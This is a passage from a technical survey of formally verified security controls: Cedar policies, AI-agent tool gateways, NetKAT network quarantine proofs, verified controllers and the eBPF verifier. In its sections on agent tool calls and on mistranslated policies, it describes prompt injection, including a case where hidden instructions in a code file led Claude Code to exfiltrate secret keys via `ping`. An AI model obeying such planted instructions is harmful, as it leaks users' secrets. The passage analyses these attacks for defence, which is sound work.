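Guarantees about rules are of little use if the engine applies the rules incorrectly. To address this, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) wrote Cedar twice, as they describe in *How We Built Cedar*. They wrote a short, readable model in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and production code in Rust, for speed and practical use. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code 15,693, including a parser that has no counterpart in the model.

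They proved seven properties of the model:

- If any forbid rule applies, the engine denies the request.
- If no permit rule applies, the engine denies the request.
- If the engine allows a request, some permit rule applied.
- The order of the rules and any duplicates among them don't affect the decision.
- When the engine skips rules that it considers irrelevant to a request, the decision stays the same.
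- A rule that passes the validator never causes a type error.
- Every function finishes.

The proofs take 5,714 lines, of which 4,686 concern the validator. While trying to complete them, the developers found four bugs in the validator, including one that made it run forever on certain inputs.

These proofs don't apply to the Rust code directly, so the developers test whether it behaves like the model. They generate random policies, data and requests, give them to both the model and the Rust code, and look for different answers. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most go through millions of inputs. For parts of the code that have no model, the developers test simpler properties. For example, printing a policy and reading it back in should give the same policy.

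| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | 4 |
| Comparing Rust decisions with the model's | 6 |
| Comparing the Rust validator with the model's | 4 |
| Printing policies and reading them back | 6 |
| Reformatting policies and reading them back | 2 |
| Checking that validated policies cause no type errors | 3 |

Some of these bugs could be serious in a security policy. The Rust code accepted octal numbers in IPv4 addresses, and the model did not. In octal, 010 means 8, so one program can read 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1 and another as 10.0.0.1, and one of those machines may be outside a red team's scope. The model also had bugs, including one that made it reject a valid IPv6 address. After finding that the two versions measured string length differently, the developers removed a feature that they decided would confuse users more than it helped them.

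Testing also missed at least nine bugs. It missed the validator's endless loop because the inputs that trigger it are so rare. It also missed a bug in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that tests whether something belongs to a group. Many access rules depend on `in`, but the random tests never produced an input that exposed the bug.

### What remains unproved

Nobody has proved that the Rust code matches the model. Disselkoen and colleagues considered running the Lean version in production, but few programmers know Lean and failures would be hard to debug. They also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but judged that the available tools couldn't handle it. Their compromise seems sensible, but users must still trust the Rust code and the parser, which isn't modelled. A parser bug can change the meaning of a rule before the engine evaluates it.

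The solver's answers can be trusted only if the translation from rules to formulas and the solver itself, a program called CVC5, are both correct. Cutler and colleagues list a verified compiler among their contributions, but in 2024 they had proved the translation correct only on paper and were still working on the Lean proof.

Cedar gets all its facts from the application, so a mislabelled domain controller defeats the repaired rule just as it defeated the guard on the four-host network. The limit of two isolated hosts is even harder to enforce because Cedar keeps no state between requests. The application would have to put the current count in the context, and the race between parallel playbook branches could return. Similarly, for a rule like "collect the evidence before restoring the host", the application has to record whether anyone has collected the evidence. Dogwood, an extension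 of Cedar, lets rules refer to earlier events.

### Tool calls by AI agents

AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents. AWS made AgentCore's policy feature generally available in thirteen regions in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against Cedar rules. Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks any call that no rule permits. It also removes from the agent's tool list any tool that the rules would always deny.

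AWS recommends treating the language model as an untrusted component. A model can make things up, and attackers can hide instructions in the data it reads (prompt injection). The gateway's decision doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so an attacker who deceives the model still can't get a forbidden call through. The guarantee covers only calls that pass through the gateway, so an agent that can also run commands outside it can bypass the check.

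The rules also need facts that the model can't invent. In AWS's retail example, the customer's status comes from a signed login token, while the model supplies the size of the order. A response agent needs the same separation. In AWS's examples, the resource in each request is the gateway, and the model writes the arguments that describe the call. A rule can check the name of the machine to be isolated, such as "dc", but if another argument gives the machine's type, a deceived model can enter "workstation" there. It would be safer to offer separate tools for workstations and servers, and have the workstation tool look up each machine's type in the inventory. Cedar could then permit the workstation tool and not the server tool.

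Before a policy takes effect, AWS runs an analysis to find rules that can't have been intended. One of AWS's examples permits a refund only if the customer's status is both gold and platinum, so it never permits any. Another permits a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, so it permits every discount. The analysis also finds permit rules that a forbid rule completely cancels.

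### Turning written instructions into Cedar

Most organisations have their security rules in ordinary prose, which someone has to translate into Cedar. AgentCore lets customers describe a rule in plain language and has a language model translate it into Cedar. The service then runs the validator and the solver on the result and uses any errors to guide corrections. AWS claims this makes the rules significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

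*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) tested a similar pipeline. A program derives a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. Gemini 3 Pro then writes rules from the agent's instructions and any policy documents. Cedar's own tools check the rules for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, contradictions and rules that have no effect. Another language model judges whether the rules match the original text.

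Their test used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier written an 88-rule safety policy for it and hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues translated the whole policy automatically and replayed recorded agent runs against the translated policy. The agents had used basic web requests, purpose-built tools, or purpose-built tools with the hand-coded checks added.

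| Tasks and tools | Runs blocked | Blocked among runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary, purpose-built tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary, tools with earlier checks | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial, web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial, purpose-built tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial, tools with earlier checks | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

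Mondl and colleagues take the high figures as a sign of good coverage. The adversarial rows do look good, but the ordinary rows are worrying because the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, even though nobody was trying to make it misbehave. A single rule forbidding all changes would have scored 100%. The two rules that fired most often require the user's confirmation before a change, but these runs were recordings, so the agents couldn't ask for confirmation after a refusal. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage, not whether agents could still do their work, and warn that developers may switch off a policy that is too strict.

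The results also don't show how many of the 88 rules the translation covers. During the replay, 15 rules from the written policy fired at least once, as did 14 others that Claude Opus 4.7 had copied from the earlier project's server code. With purpose-built tools, 94 of the 173 blocked ordinary runs had never tried to change a record, which contradicts the paper's claim that Cedar can't block such runs.

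The published rules show how much can remain outside the proof. The first rule permits everything, which switches off Cedar's default denial, so any dangerous call that the other rules miss goes through. Many rules depend on facts that a separate program computes. For example, the program decides whether the user asked for urgency by searching the conversation for words like "rush" and "asap". Mondl and colleagues left out some privacy rules, including one against revealing more patient information than necessary, because no formal condition could express them.

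*AutoCedar* (2026) describes a pipeline that sets a policy's requirements before a model writes it. The requirements come from material that has already been reviewed, and each one traces back to a sentence in the source. The model then writes a policy, and the solver returns counterexamples until the policy meets the unchanged requirements. On 200 cases with a known correct policy, the pipeline produced an equivalent policy 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

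A second test used requests drawn from written requirements in healthcare, education and conference management. *AutoCedar*'s schema could express 85.4% of the requests, and its policy decided 99.3% of those correctly. That is about 85% of all requests, compared with about 35% for direct generation. Setting the target first seems to help a lot. But 22 of the 200 policies were still not equivalent to the correct one, which is too many for policies that might control who can isolate a server.

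### VeriGuard and ActGov

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses Python instead of a policy language. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, along with formal conditions that state what must be true before and after the function runs. The system asks the user about ambiguities and runs automatically generated tests. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

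The benchmark results are impressive, but they don't show that the proofs contributed much. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. A simpler defence, which just asked a language model whether each action followed the rules, also stopped every attack, but agents completed only 40.2% of their tasks with it, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the verifier, so the benchmark couldn't have shown any further security gain from the proofs.

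The agents' results depended heavily on how VeriGuard responded when it detected a violation. When it ended the whole task, agents completed no tasks. When it only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, agents completed 62.1% of tasks, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the offending tool call and asking for a new plan gave the best results.

VeriGuard also relies on a language model at run time, to extract the Python function's inputs, such as the recipient of an email, from the agent's text. If the model extracts the wrong recipient, the function can make the wrong decision about the email even though it has been proven correct.

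Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, try to reduce this dependence. Their system describes each proposed action with a fixed set of records, each of which has a limited number of possible values. One records whether the task allows the tool, for example, and another where an argument came from. The system uses the same records for the proof and for the checks during the run. A language model drafts the rules, and a solver called Z3 tests them against safety assertions that people have set in advance. For each assertion, it searches for:

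```
a record r and a decision v such that
    r has only permitted values,
    the policy gives decision v for r, and
    r and v together violate the assertion
```

If Z3 finds such a case, the system revises the rules. If Z3 finds no such case for any assertion, the system sends the rules to an administrator to confirm. Because there are finitely many combinations of values, finding no such case rules it out for all of them.

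Ordinary code can fill in many of the records from the state of the system. A language model still fills in those that require understanding text, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email. If the model labels an attacker's address as the user's, the verified rules may allow the message to be sent. Limiting the model to a few possible answers reduces the ways it can be wrong, but it can still choose the wrong one.

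### Proofs about a mistranslated policy

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, argues that enforcing a policy perfectly doesn't show that it matches what people wanted, an objection that applies to all these systems. Ideally, the written instructions and the formal policy would lead to the same decision in every situation. Nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous and any automated judge of its meaning will sometimes be wrong.

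One of the paper's cases shows how a badly chosen rule can cause harm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it allowed `ping` without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and include them in a `ping` command, which sent them to the attacker as part of an ordinary address lookup. A correct proof that the agent ran only commands its rules allowed would not have prevented the leak.

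The isolation rule is a good test of the possible replies to this objection. Suppose the written instruction was "The agent may isolate workstations with severe alerts, and any with ransomware." The author meant any workstation with ransomware, but the model translated this as any machine with ransomware and produced version 2.

Checking version 2 against the schema doesn't reveal its mistake, because all its names and types are correct. Searching for rules that always or never allow an action doesn't reveal it either, because version 2 does neither. These checks still catch other mistakes, such as a reference to a tool that doesn't exist.

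Anyone who saw a counterexample in which the rule let the agent isolate `Server::"dc"` would notice the problem. But the solver needs a property to check or an earlier version to compare with, and a first translation has no earlier version. Somebody therefore has to state that the agent must never isolate a server. If the same model derives that condition from the same sentence, it may repeat its misreading, and the verifier would then prove that version 2 is correct. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of VeriGuard's verification depends on the user checking the conditions. ActGov's safety assertions avoid this problem if people choose them independently of the translation.

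Administrators review policies best when there is little to review. People easily overlook a missing pair of brackets, especially in a long policy. They are more likely to be right about a short statement like "the agent never isolates a server", or about a single example request. None of the figures above measures how often they would catch a mistake in practice.

The objection is therefore strong when a model writes both the policy and the property to prove, but weaker when a person has written or carefully checked the property. A proof that no rule lets the agent isolate a server is still valuable even if the model got the rest of the instructions wrong. It doesn't ensure that the agent can isolate an infected workstation when necessary, and it doesn't protect against a danger that nobody thought to write down, as with `ping`.

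## NetKAT and machine-verified network controllers

A Cedar rule determines whether an agent may isolate w1, but not whether w1 then loses its connection. That depends on how the isolation server handles the request. Often it changes the network's forwarding rules, which determine where each switch sends the packets it receives. Blocking an address changes these rules too. Forwarding rules are simple enough that a proof can cover every possible packet, and researchers have built a controller with a proof that it installs the rules its operator asked for.

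Most of this work assumes *software-defined networking* (SDN). In a traditional network, each router and firewall runs its own protocols with its own settings, so predicting the network's behaviour requires understanding all of them. In SDN, a single program, the *controller*, sets the rules in every switch's *flow table*. Each rule has a pattern to compare with a packet's header, an action such as "send out of port 3" or "drop", and a priority for when several patterns match. If no rule matches, the switch sends the packet to the controller. OpenFlow is a common standard for the messages between controller and switches.

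### The NetKAT language

*NetKAT* (Anderson, Foster and colleagues, 2014) defines a small language for describing what a network does to packets. A packet is a record with a fixed set of fields, such as its source, destination and current location. A program takes one packet and returns a set of packets, which is empty if the network drops the packet and has several members if the network copies it.

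| Term | Effect on a packet |
|---|---|
| f = v | keeps the packet if field f has the value v, otherwise drops it |
| f ← v | sets field f to v |
| p + q | runs p and q on separate copies and collects all the results |
| p · q | runs p, then runs q on each result |
| p* | runs p any number of times, including none |
| 0 and 1 | drop every packet, and keep every packet unchanged |

These are enough to express "if b then p else q", which is b · p + ¬b · q. A further term, `dup`, records the packet's current fields, so an equation can cover the packet's route as well as where it ends up.

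The star allows unlimited repetition, which usually makes programs hard to check. NetKAT avoids this problem because a packet has finitely many fields, each with finitely many possible values, and a program can only compare a field with a constant or set it to one. Switch hardware works in much the same way, so the restriction rules out little that a switch can do.

Two programs are equivalent, written p ≡ q, if they return the same results for every packet. NetKAT has a short list of axioms for proving equivalences by rewriting, as in school algebra. Some are general laws, such as p · (q + r) ≡ p · q + p · r, and others concern packets. *Explaining Safety Failures in NetKAT* (2021) describes two of the packet axioms: if a program sets the same field twice in a row, only the second value counts, and a field can't have two different values at once.

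Anderson and colleagues proved that these axioms are sound, meaning that every equation derived from them is true for all packets, and complete, meaning that they suffice to prove every true equation the language can state.

### A quarantine as an equation

Suppose the four hosts from the earlier example plug into one switch. The field `at` holds the port where a packet currently is, and each port has the name of its host. Normal forwarding moves each packet to the port of its destination. The quarantine, q, first drops anything at w1's port:

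```
net  =  dst=w1 · at←w1  +  dst=w2 · at←w2  +  dst=w3 · at←w3  +  dst=dc · at←dc
q    =  at≠w1 · net
```

To state that no packet from w1 reaches the domain controller, take the packets at w1's port, let the network process them any number of times and keep those at dc's port. Nothing should be left:

```
at=w1 · q* · at=dc  ≡  0
```

The derivation takes a few lines.

```
   at=w1 · q* · at=dc
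≡  at=w1 · (1 + q · q*) · at=dc                          (a)
≡  at=w1 · at=dc  +  at=w1 · q · q* · at=dc              (b)
≡  at=w1 · at=dc  +  at=w1 · at≠w1 · net · q* · at=dc    (c)
≡  0 + 0                                                 (d)
≡  0
```

Line (a) splits the repetition into "no steps" and "at least one step". Line (b) multiplies out the brackets, and line (c) inserts the definition of q. In line (d) both terms vanish, the first because a packet can't be at two ports at once and the second because it can't be both at w1 and not at w1. The derivation doesn't use the contents of `net`, so it would be the same for a network with a thousand switches.

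The proof breaks if the quarantine is changed slightly to `src≠w1 · net`, which tests a packet's source address, as many blocking rules do. Malware on w1 can write any source address into its packets. A packet at w1's port with source w2 and destination dc passes the test and reaches the domain controller, so the equation is false. It holds only if `src=w1` is added to the left side, which assumes that the malware does not forge its source address.

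A network that drops every packet also satisfies the equation, so the owner should check that the other hosts still have service. Cornell PL's *NetKAT Language*, a set of course notes, tests whether one place is reachable from another by checking that a term is *not* equal to 0. If `at=w2 · q* · at=dc` isn't 0, at least one packet can get from w2 to the domain controller. A stronger check covers all of w2's packets for the domain controller:

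```
at=w2 · dst=dc · at←dc  ≤  q*
```

The sign ≤ means that the right side can produce every result that the left side can. The inequality holds for q, but it would fail for a network that dropped every packet.

The same form of equation can show that a red team is confined. If `lab` is the port where the attack software connects and `out` is the link to the internet, a proof that `at=lab · net* · at=out` equals 0 shows that no packet from the test can leave through that link. As in the inventory example, these proofs all depend on the names being right. If someone moves w1's cable to another port, the equation stays true even though w1 is back online.

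### The cost of checking

People don't have to find such derivations by hand, because an algorithm can decide whether any two NetKAT programs are equivalent. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the number of possible packets, which is 10²⁰ for packets with just ten fields of 100 values each.

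*KATch* (Moeller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) gets around this in most practical cases by representing sets of packets, and changes to them, as compact decision diagrams. It typically checks reachability in well under a second, orders of magnitude faster than earlier NetKAT tools. When an equation fails, it can compute the exact set of packets for which it fails. For the quarantine that tests source addresses, the owner would see from that set that w1 only has to fake its address to escape.

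An earlier version of the KATch paper had a mistake in the procedure that puts the diagrams into a standard form, and a matching mistake in the published proof that the procedure was correct. Moeller and colleagues have corrected both. The error is a good reason to have a computer check proofs about verification tools.

### A controller proved correct in Coq

A controller can install the wrong rules for a correct policy, just as Cedar's engine could misapply one. *Machine-Verified Network Controllers* (Guha, Reitblatt and Foster, 2013) presents the first controller with a machine-checked proof that it installs the right rules. The proof is written in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. Operators write policies in NetCore, a predecessor of NetKAT. The proof covers the controller itself, whereas in some other designs a small verified component supervises an untrusted controller.

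The first theorem is that the compiler turns any NetCore program into a flow table for each switch that treats every packet, on every port, exactly as the program would. While proving this, Guha and colleagues found serious bugs in the existing NetCore compiler. One involved rules that match an IP address without also specifying that the packet is an IP packet. Switches ignore the address in such rules, so the rules match all traffic. The old compiler turned "send packets from 10.0.0.1 out of port 5" into a table that sent all traffic out of port 5. The same bug in a quarantine rule would cut off the whole network.

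Two other systems, PANE and Nettle, had similar bugs. PANE's developers had already proved part of its compiler correct in Coq, but their proof left out some details of how flow tables work, and the bugs were in those details.

The second theorem concerns the messages that install the tables. A switch may process these messages in any order. If it installs a general rule to forward traffic before the rule that blocks SSH (a protocol for remote login), SSH packets get through until the blocking rule is installed. For one three-rule table in the paper, only one of the six possible orders is safe throughout. The controller therefore sends *barrier* messages, which force a switch to finish processing all earlier messages before it continues. Several unverified controllers of the time neglected this.

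To prove that the barriers are in the right places, Guha and colleagues wrote a mathematical model of OpenFlow, whose official specification was 42 pages of prose and C definitions. In their model, switches can reorder packets and messages. They proved that this detailed model and the simple NetCore description are *weakly bisimilar*, which means each can match every packet-processing step of the other, apart from internal steps such as moving a packet from a buffer to a cable. Anything an operator proves about a packet's path in NetCore therefore also holds in the detailed model.

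The model simplifies real switches in ways that matter for defence. It assumes that flow tables can grow without limit, but a real switch has limited memory for rules and may have no room for a new blocking rule. It leaves out error messages, so it can't represent a switch that rejects a rule. It also leaves out packet loss and rules that modify packets. Packet loss doesn't weaken a quarantine, because a lost packet only travels part of a path that the model already contains. The condition that the controller eventually processes every message holds only if neither the controller nor its link to the switches fails.

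The trusted base also includes about 1,600 lines of unverified code that translate between the model's messages and the full OpenFlow format. Coq generated the controller's program from 12,000 lines of definitions and proofs.

Guha and colleagues measured how many messages per second each of four controllers could handle while running a trivial program that forwards every packet everywhere.

| Controller | Messages per second |
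|---|---|
| Earlier NetCore, unverified | 26,022 |
| NOX | 16,997 |
| Verified NetCore | 9,437 |
| POX | 6,150 |

The verified controller was nearly three times slower than its unverified predecessor. Guha and colleagues attribute this to a less optimised message library and the older version's better use of multiple processor cores. Their explanation seems plausible because a finished proof adds no work at run time. The controller's throughput matters less when the switches do most of the forwarding. On a simulated network with six switches, the two controllers produced almost the same amount of control traffic.

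### Forbidden packets during a change

A network can let a forbidden packet through while it changes from one policy to another, even if both policies are correct. The controller can't update all switches at once, so for a while some follow the old rules and others the new ones. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with an entry switch and three filtering switches, F1, F2 and F3. The security policy forbids SSH from guests and unknown machines and allows it for students and faculty. When the load on F1 grows, the operator moves guest traffic to F2.

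| Traffic from | Old route | New route |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown machines | F1, which blocks SSH | F1, which blocks SSH |
| Guests | F1, which blocks SSH | F2, which blocks SSH |
| Students | F2, which allows everything | F3, which allows everything |
| Faculty | F3, which allows everything | F3, which allows everything |

Both columns satisfy the policy. But if the entry switch changes first, guests' SSH packets go to F2 while F2 still allows everything. If F2 changes first, it blocks the students' SSH traffic. Changing every switch at once wouldn't work either, because a student's packet already on its way to F2 would arrive to find the new rules. A safe order exists here, with a pause midway to let packets in transit arrive, but some changes have no safe order.

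Reitblatt and colleagues' solution is *per-packet consistency*, meaning that the network handles each packet entirely by the old rules or entirely by the new ones. They achieve it with a two-phase update:

1. The controller installs the new rules on the inner switches next to the old ones. The new rules apply only to packets with a new version number.
2. The controller changes the switches at the edge, one by one, so that they stamp arriving packets with the new number.
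3. When the last packet with the old number has left, the controller deletes the old rules.

They proved that a per-packet consistent update preserves every property of individual packets' paths that both policies have, and checked the main theorems in Coq. Any path a packet takes during the update is also possible under the old policy or the new one, so it obeys any rule that all paths under both policies obey. They also proved the converse, that an update that preserves all such properties must be per-packet consistent.

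Sukapuram and Barua (2023), in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, point out that the two-phase method doesn't specify how the controller can tell that the last old packet has left, or how to recover if the update fails partway.

The method also needs extra space in the switches' rule tables. Reitblatt and colleagues tested it on simulated networks of 48 switches and 192 hosts. The number of rules on the worst-affected switch temporarily rose by 80% to 100%, which is a problem because the verified controller's proof assumes unlimited tables. An optimised version that replaces only the changed paths needed 39% to 59% as many installation messages as the full method for updates to ordinary routes, but saved nothing in two of nine tests with group broadcasts. The simulator couldn't give realistic timings, so the tests don't show how long an update takes.

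A quarantine differs from the SSH example because the old policy lets w1 reach the domain controller. The theorem preserves only properties that both policies guarantee, so it doesn't limit how long w1 stays online. Dropping packets at w1's own port is consistent without a two-phase update, because each packet enters the network only once and meets either the old rule or the new one at that port.

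### Use on real networks

Guha and colleagues deployed their controllers on real hardware, and one of the researchers ran his home network on a NetCore controller for a month. Devices kept joining and leaving that network, which the OpenFlow model doesn't cover. The part that installed the rules was therefore unverified, although the compiler was verified.

Operators of production networks have mostly checked the configuration instead of proving the controller correct. Microsoft built SecGuru, which uses the solver Z3 to check firewall rules and access lists in its Azure cloud. AWS built Tiros to determine which machines in a customer's virtual network can reach each other. Like Cedar policy analysis, these tools can be added to an existing system. But they can't guarantee that the switches process their instructions in the order a checker assumes, a weakness that Guha and colleagues criticised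 in several early tools.

Speed used to be another obstacle. In 2012, Reitblatt and colleagues' checker took under a second for tens of switches but over an hour for hundreds of switches with hundreds of thousands of rules. A defender can't wait an hour to quarantine a machine that is spreading ransomware. KATch's benchmark results, some of them on models of real network layouts, suggest that checking each change before making it is now realistic, but they don't show how the tool would perform in an operator's daily work.

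### Stateful firewalls and encrypted tunnels

A NetKAT program always treats identical packets identically, whereas a *stateful firewall* takes earlier packets into account. For example, it may let a packet in from the internet only if a machine inside the network has already contacted the sender. *Concurrent NetKAT* (2022) extends the language to model this behaviour by adding state that persists between packets.

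Stateful devices also complicate updates, because switching policies mid-connection can break the connection. Reitblatt and colleagues propose *per-flow consistency*, in which all packets of one connection follow the same policy. Their system keeps the old rules for existing connections until no matching packet has arrived for some time. They had not yet proved this method correct in 2012. It would be the wrong choice for a quarantine, since malware with an open connection to the domain controller could keep the old rules in force by continuing to send packets.

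Tunnels cause a different problem. A tunnel wraps a packet inside another one with new headers, and the receiving end removes the wrapping. Packets can be wrapped any number of times, so NetKAT's fixed set of fields can't represent every layer. Jacobs, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StacKAT*, give each packet a stack, with instructions to add a value to the top and remove it. Entering a tunnel puts the original headers on the stack, and leaving the tunnel restores them. They proved that an algorithm can still decide whether two programs are equivalent, even though unlimited stacks make the number of possible packets infinite.

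Encryption hides the inner headers from the switches, so no forwarding rule can test them. Suppose the owner blocks only packets from w1 addressed to the domain controller. Malware on w1 can send encrypted packets to a company VPN server, which decrypts them and forwards their contents to the domain controller. The equation "no packet from w1 reaches dc" can still be true, because a packet that leaves the modelled network and comes back counts as a new packet. The full quarantine doesn't have this weakness, because it drops every packet at w1's port, whatever its headers. It would still miss a second connection, such as a mobile modem, that nobody had included in `net`.

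## Checked code in the kernel, from the eBPF verifier to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage

Forwarding rules can cut w1 off from the network, but they can't show which program on w1 opened a connection or stop a program that is encrypting files. Software that does those things runs on the machine itself, often inside the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The kernel can access all of the machine's memory, so a mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine instead of just one program.

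Attackers change their methods often, so defenders want to update this software without replacing the kernel each time. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel if the programs pass an automatic check. On Windows, the security company CrowdStrike instead installs a kernel driver and sends it new detection rules as data. On 19 July 2024, one of those updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

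### A small language for kernel programs

The Linux system is eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter). An eBPF program is a list of simple instructions that work on eleven registers, each holding a 64-bit number. It runs whenever a particular event occurs, such as the arrival of a packet. Developers usually write the program in C and compile it to these instructions. The kernel's *verifier* checks the instructions, not the C code, so a compiler bug can't get an unsafe program past it.

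*Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Gershuni, Amit and colleagues, 2019) describes the restrictions that make this check practical. A program can't allocate memory, and its jumps have fixed targets. It can use only a few regions of memory, including the packet, a 512-byte stack for scratch data, and shared tables called maps. For anything else, it has to call one of the kernel's *helper functions*. Each type of program has its own list of permitted helpers, which works like an action vocabulary.

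Cilium and Calico use eBPF to enforce rules about which applications may exchange traffic in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run applications together. BCC and Inspektor Gadget use eBPF to observe what a machine is doing.

The verifier must establish that a program touches only its own memory, leaks no secret kernel data, and finishes. The first two are safety properties. Finishing is a liveness property, which the kind of runtime monitor Schneider studied could not enforce, so the kernel must verify it before the program runs.

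### A filter for the domain controller

Suppose the owner of the four-host network wants the domain controller to drop every packet from w1. In an ordinary IPv4 packet on an Ethernet network, the sender's address occupies bytes 26 to 29, counting from zero. This program, in a slightly simplified notation, reads those bytes and compares them with w1's address:

```
1   r2 = start of the packet
2   r3 = end of the packet
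3   r4 = r2 + 30
4   if r4 > r3 goto 8
5   r5 = the 4 bytes at r2 + 26
6   r0 = DROP
7   if r5 == W1 goto 9
8   r0 = PASS
9   exit
```

When the program ends, the kernel treats the value in r0 as the program's decision. If the packet has fewer than 30 bytes, line 4 jumps to line 8 and the packet passes.

The verifier first checks the control flow. Both jumps lead forward, so the program has no loop and must finish. The verifier also rejects programs with unreachable instructions, but every line here can be reached from line 1.

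It then follows every path and records what each register can hold. This program has three paths, and the longest one goes through all nine lines:

| Line | What the verifier has established |
|---|---|
| 1 | r2 points to the start of the packet, with no bytes yet known to be readable |
| 2 | r3 points to the end of the packet |
| 3 | r4 points 30 bytes after the start |
| 4, no jump | the packet has at least 30 bytes |
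| 5 | the read covers bytes 26 to 29, all within those 30, and r5 is an ordinary number |
| 6 | r0 has a value |
| 7, no jump | r5 differs from W1 |
| 8 | r0 has a new value |
| 9 | r0 has a value, so the program may exit |

The other two paths also reach line 9 with a value in r0, so the verifier accepts the program.

If the developer miscounts and writes `r2 + 29` in line 3, passing the test in line 4 guarantees only 29 bytes, numbered 0 to 28, but line 5 still reads byte 29. A packet of exactly 29 bytes would make the program read past the end. The verifier rejects the program at line 5, whether or not such a packet ever arrives. If the developer instead deletes line 8, the path for short packets reaches the exit with nothing in r0, and the verifier rejects that program too.

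The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* gives many other examples. A program can't read stack memory it hasn't written to, because old kernel data may still be there. After looking something up in a map, it has to check whether the lookup found anything before using the result. If it obtains a network socket, it has to release the socket before it exits.

### Ranges, bits and loops

Many programs calculate the position of a read from data in the packet, so the verifier also has to track the minimum and maximum value of each register. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, a program reads one byte, which is between 0 and 255, and multiplies it by 14, so the result is at most 3,570. Comparisons narrow the range. After a test of whether register r1 is greater than 8, its minimum is 9 on the path where the test is true and its maximum is 8 on the path where it is false.

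The verifier also records each bit of a register as 0, 1 or unknown, which kernel developers call a *tristate number*. For instance, 01x0 stands for either 4 (0100) or 6 (0110). In the multiplication example, the last bit must be 0 because any multiple of 14 is even. The range alone would not show that, and the verifier needs such facts to check that memory reads are aligned.

To save work, the verifier skips a path if it has already accepted a more general case from the same line. If the rest of the program was safe for any r1 between 0 and 100, it is also safe for any r1 between 0 and 50.

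Linux has accepted bounded loops since version 5.3, as *PREVAIL understanding the Windows eBPF verifier* (2023) notes, although the kernel documentation still describes the verifier's first step as ruling out loops. The verifier follows a bounded loop one pass at a time and stops after examining a million instructions. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports a test with a three-instruction loop. At 50,000 passes the verifier examined 150,013 instructions, and at 350,000 passes it exceeded the limit and rejected the program.

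Branches can use up the limit much faster. In another of their test programs, each yes-or-no choice left a different value in a register, so the verifier could not skip any paths. Sixteen choices in a row made 65,536 paths, and the verifier had to check 393,224 instructions. Eighteen choices exceeded the limit.

### Safe programs that fail the check

The verifier also rejects some safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example in which a program writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. If the first record takes s bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − s:

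```
start of the second record:    s              between 0 and 800
length of the second record:   at most 800 − s   between 0 and 800
end, in reality:               at most s + (800 − s) = 800
end, from the two ranges:      at most 800 + 800 = 1600
```

The program is safe, but the verifier rejects it because it tracks the start and the length separately and loses the connection between them.

PREVAIL, the verifier that Gershuni and colleagues built, keeps some of these connections by recording limits on the difference between two values, in the form X − Y ≤ C. It can therefore prove that a program is safe if it reads at a variable position after checking that the position lies far enough before the end of the packet. Where paths meet, PREVAIL merges them into one more general description, which keeps the number of paths from exploding and lets it handle loops.

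Gershuni and colleagues developed the PREVAIL verifier on 111 real programs and then tried it on 81 others, where it raised one false alarm. It took at most 5.2 seconds per program. The Linux verifier was faster on these programs, but developers had written most of them to suit the Linux verifier. PREVAIL could prove that programs with loops used memory safely, though in 2019 it couldn't prove that they finished.

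PREVAIL became the verifier for eBPF on Windows, but Linux kept its own. In the comment *Should verification be done in the kernel?*, ecree (2019), a developer involved with eBPF, explained one obstacle to Linux adopting PREVAIL. Its method can track differences between registers or their remainders after division, but not both at once.

Other researchers have kept the Linux verifier and added an external solver for cases where the verifier can't establish that a program is safe. In the buffer example, the verifier would output the condition for an error, which is that s lies between 0 and 800 and the second record ends after byte 800. The solver, running outside the kernel, then looks for a proof that no value of s satisfies this condition, and a small checker inside the kernel checks each step. For this program the proof has 33 steps. Projects using this approach have got thousands of previously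 rejected safe programs accepted.

The proof can come from anyone, including an attacker, so the checker has to be right. In one of these projects, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker's roughly 5,000 lines of C. The checker left some proof steps unchecked and used some false rules of arithmetic, and some errors let it read memory it shouldn't. The researchers showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program.

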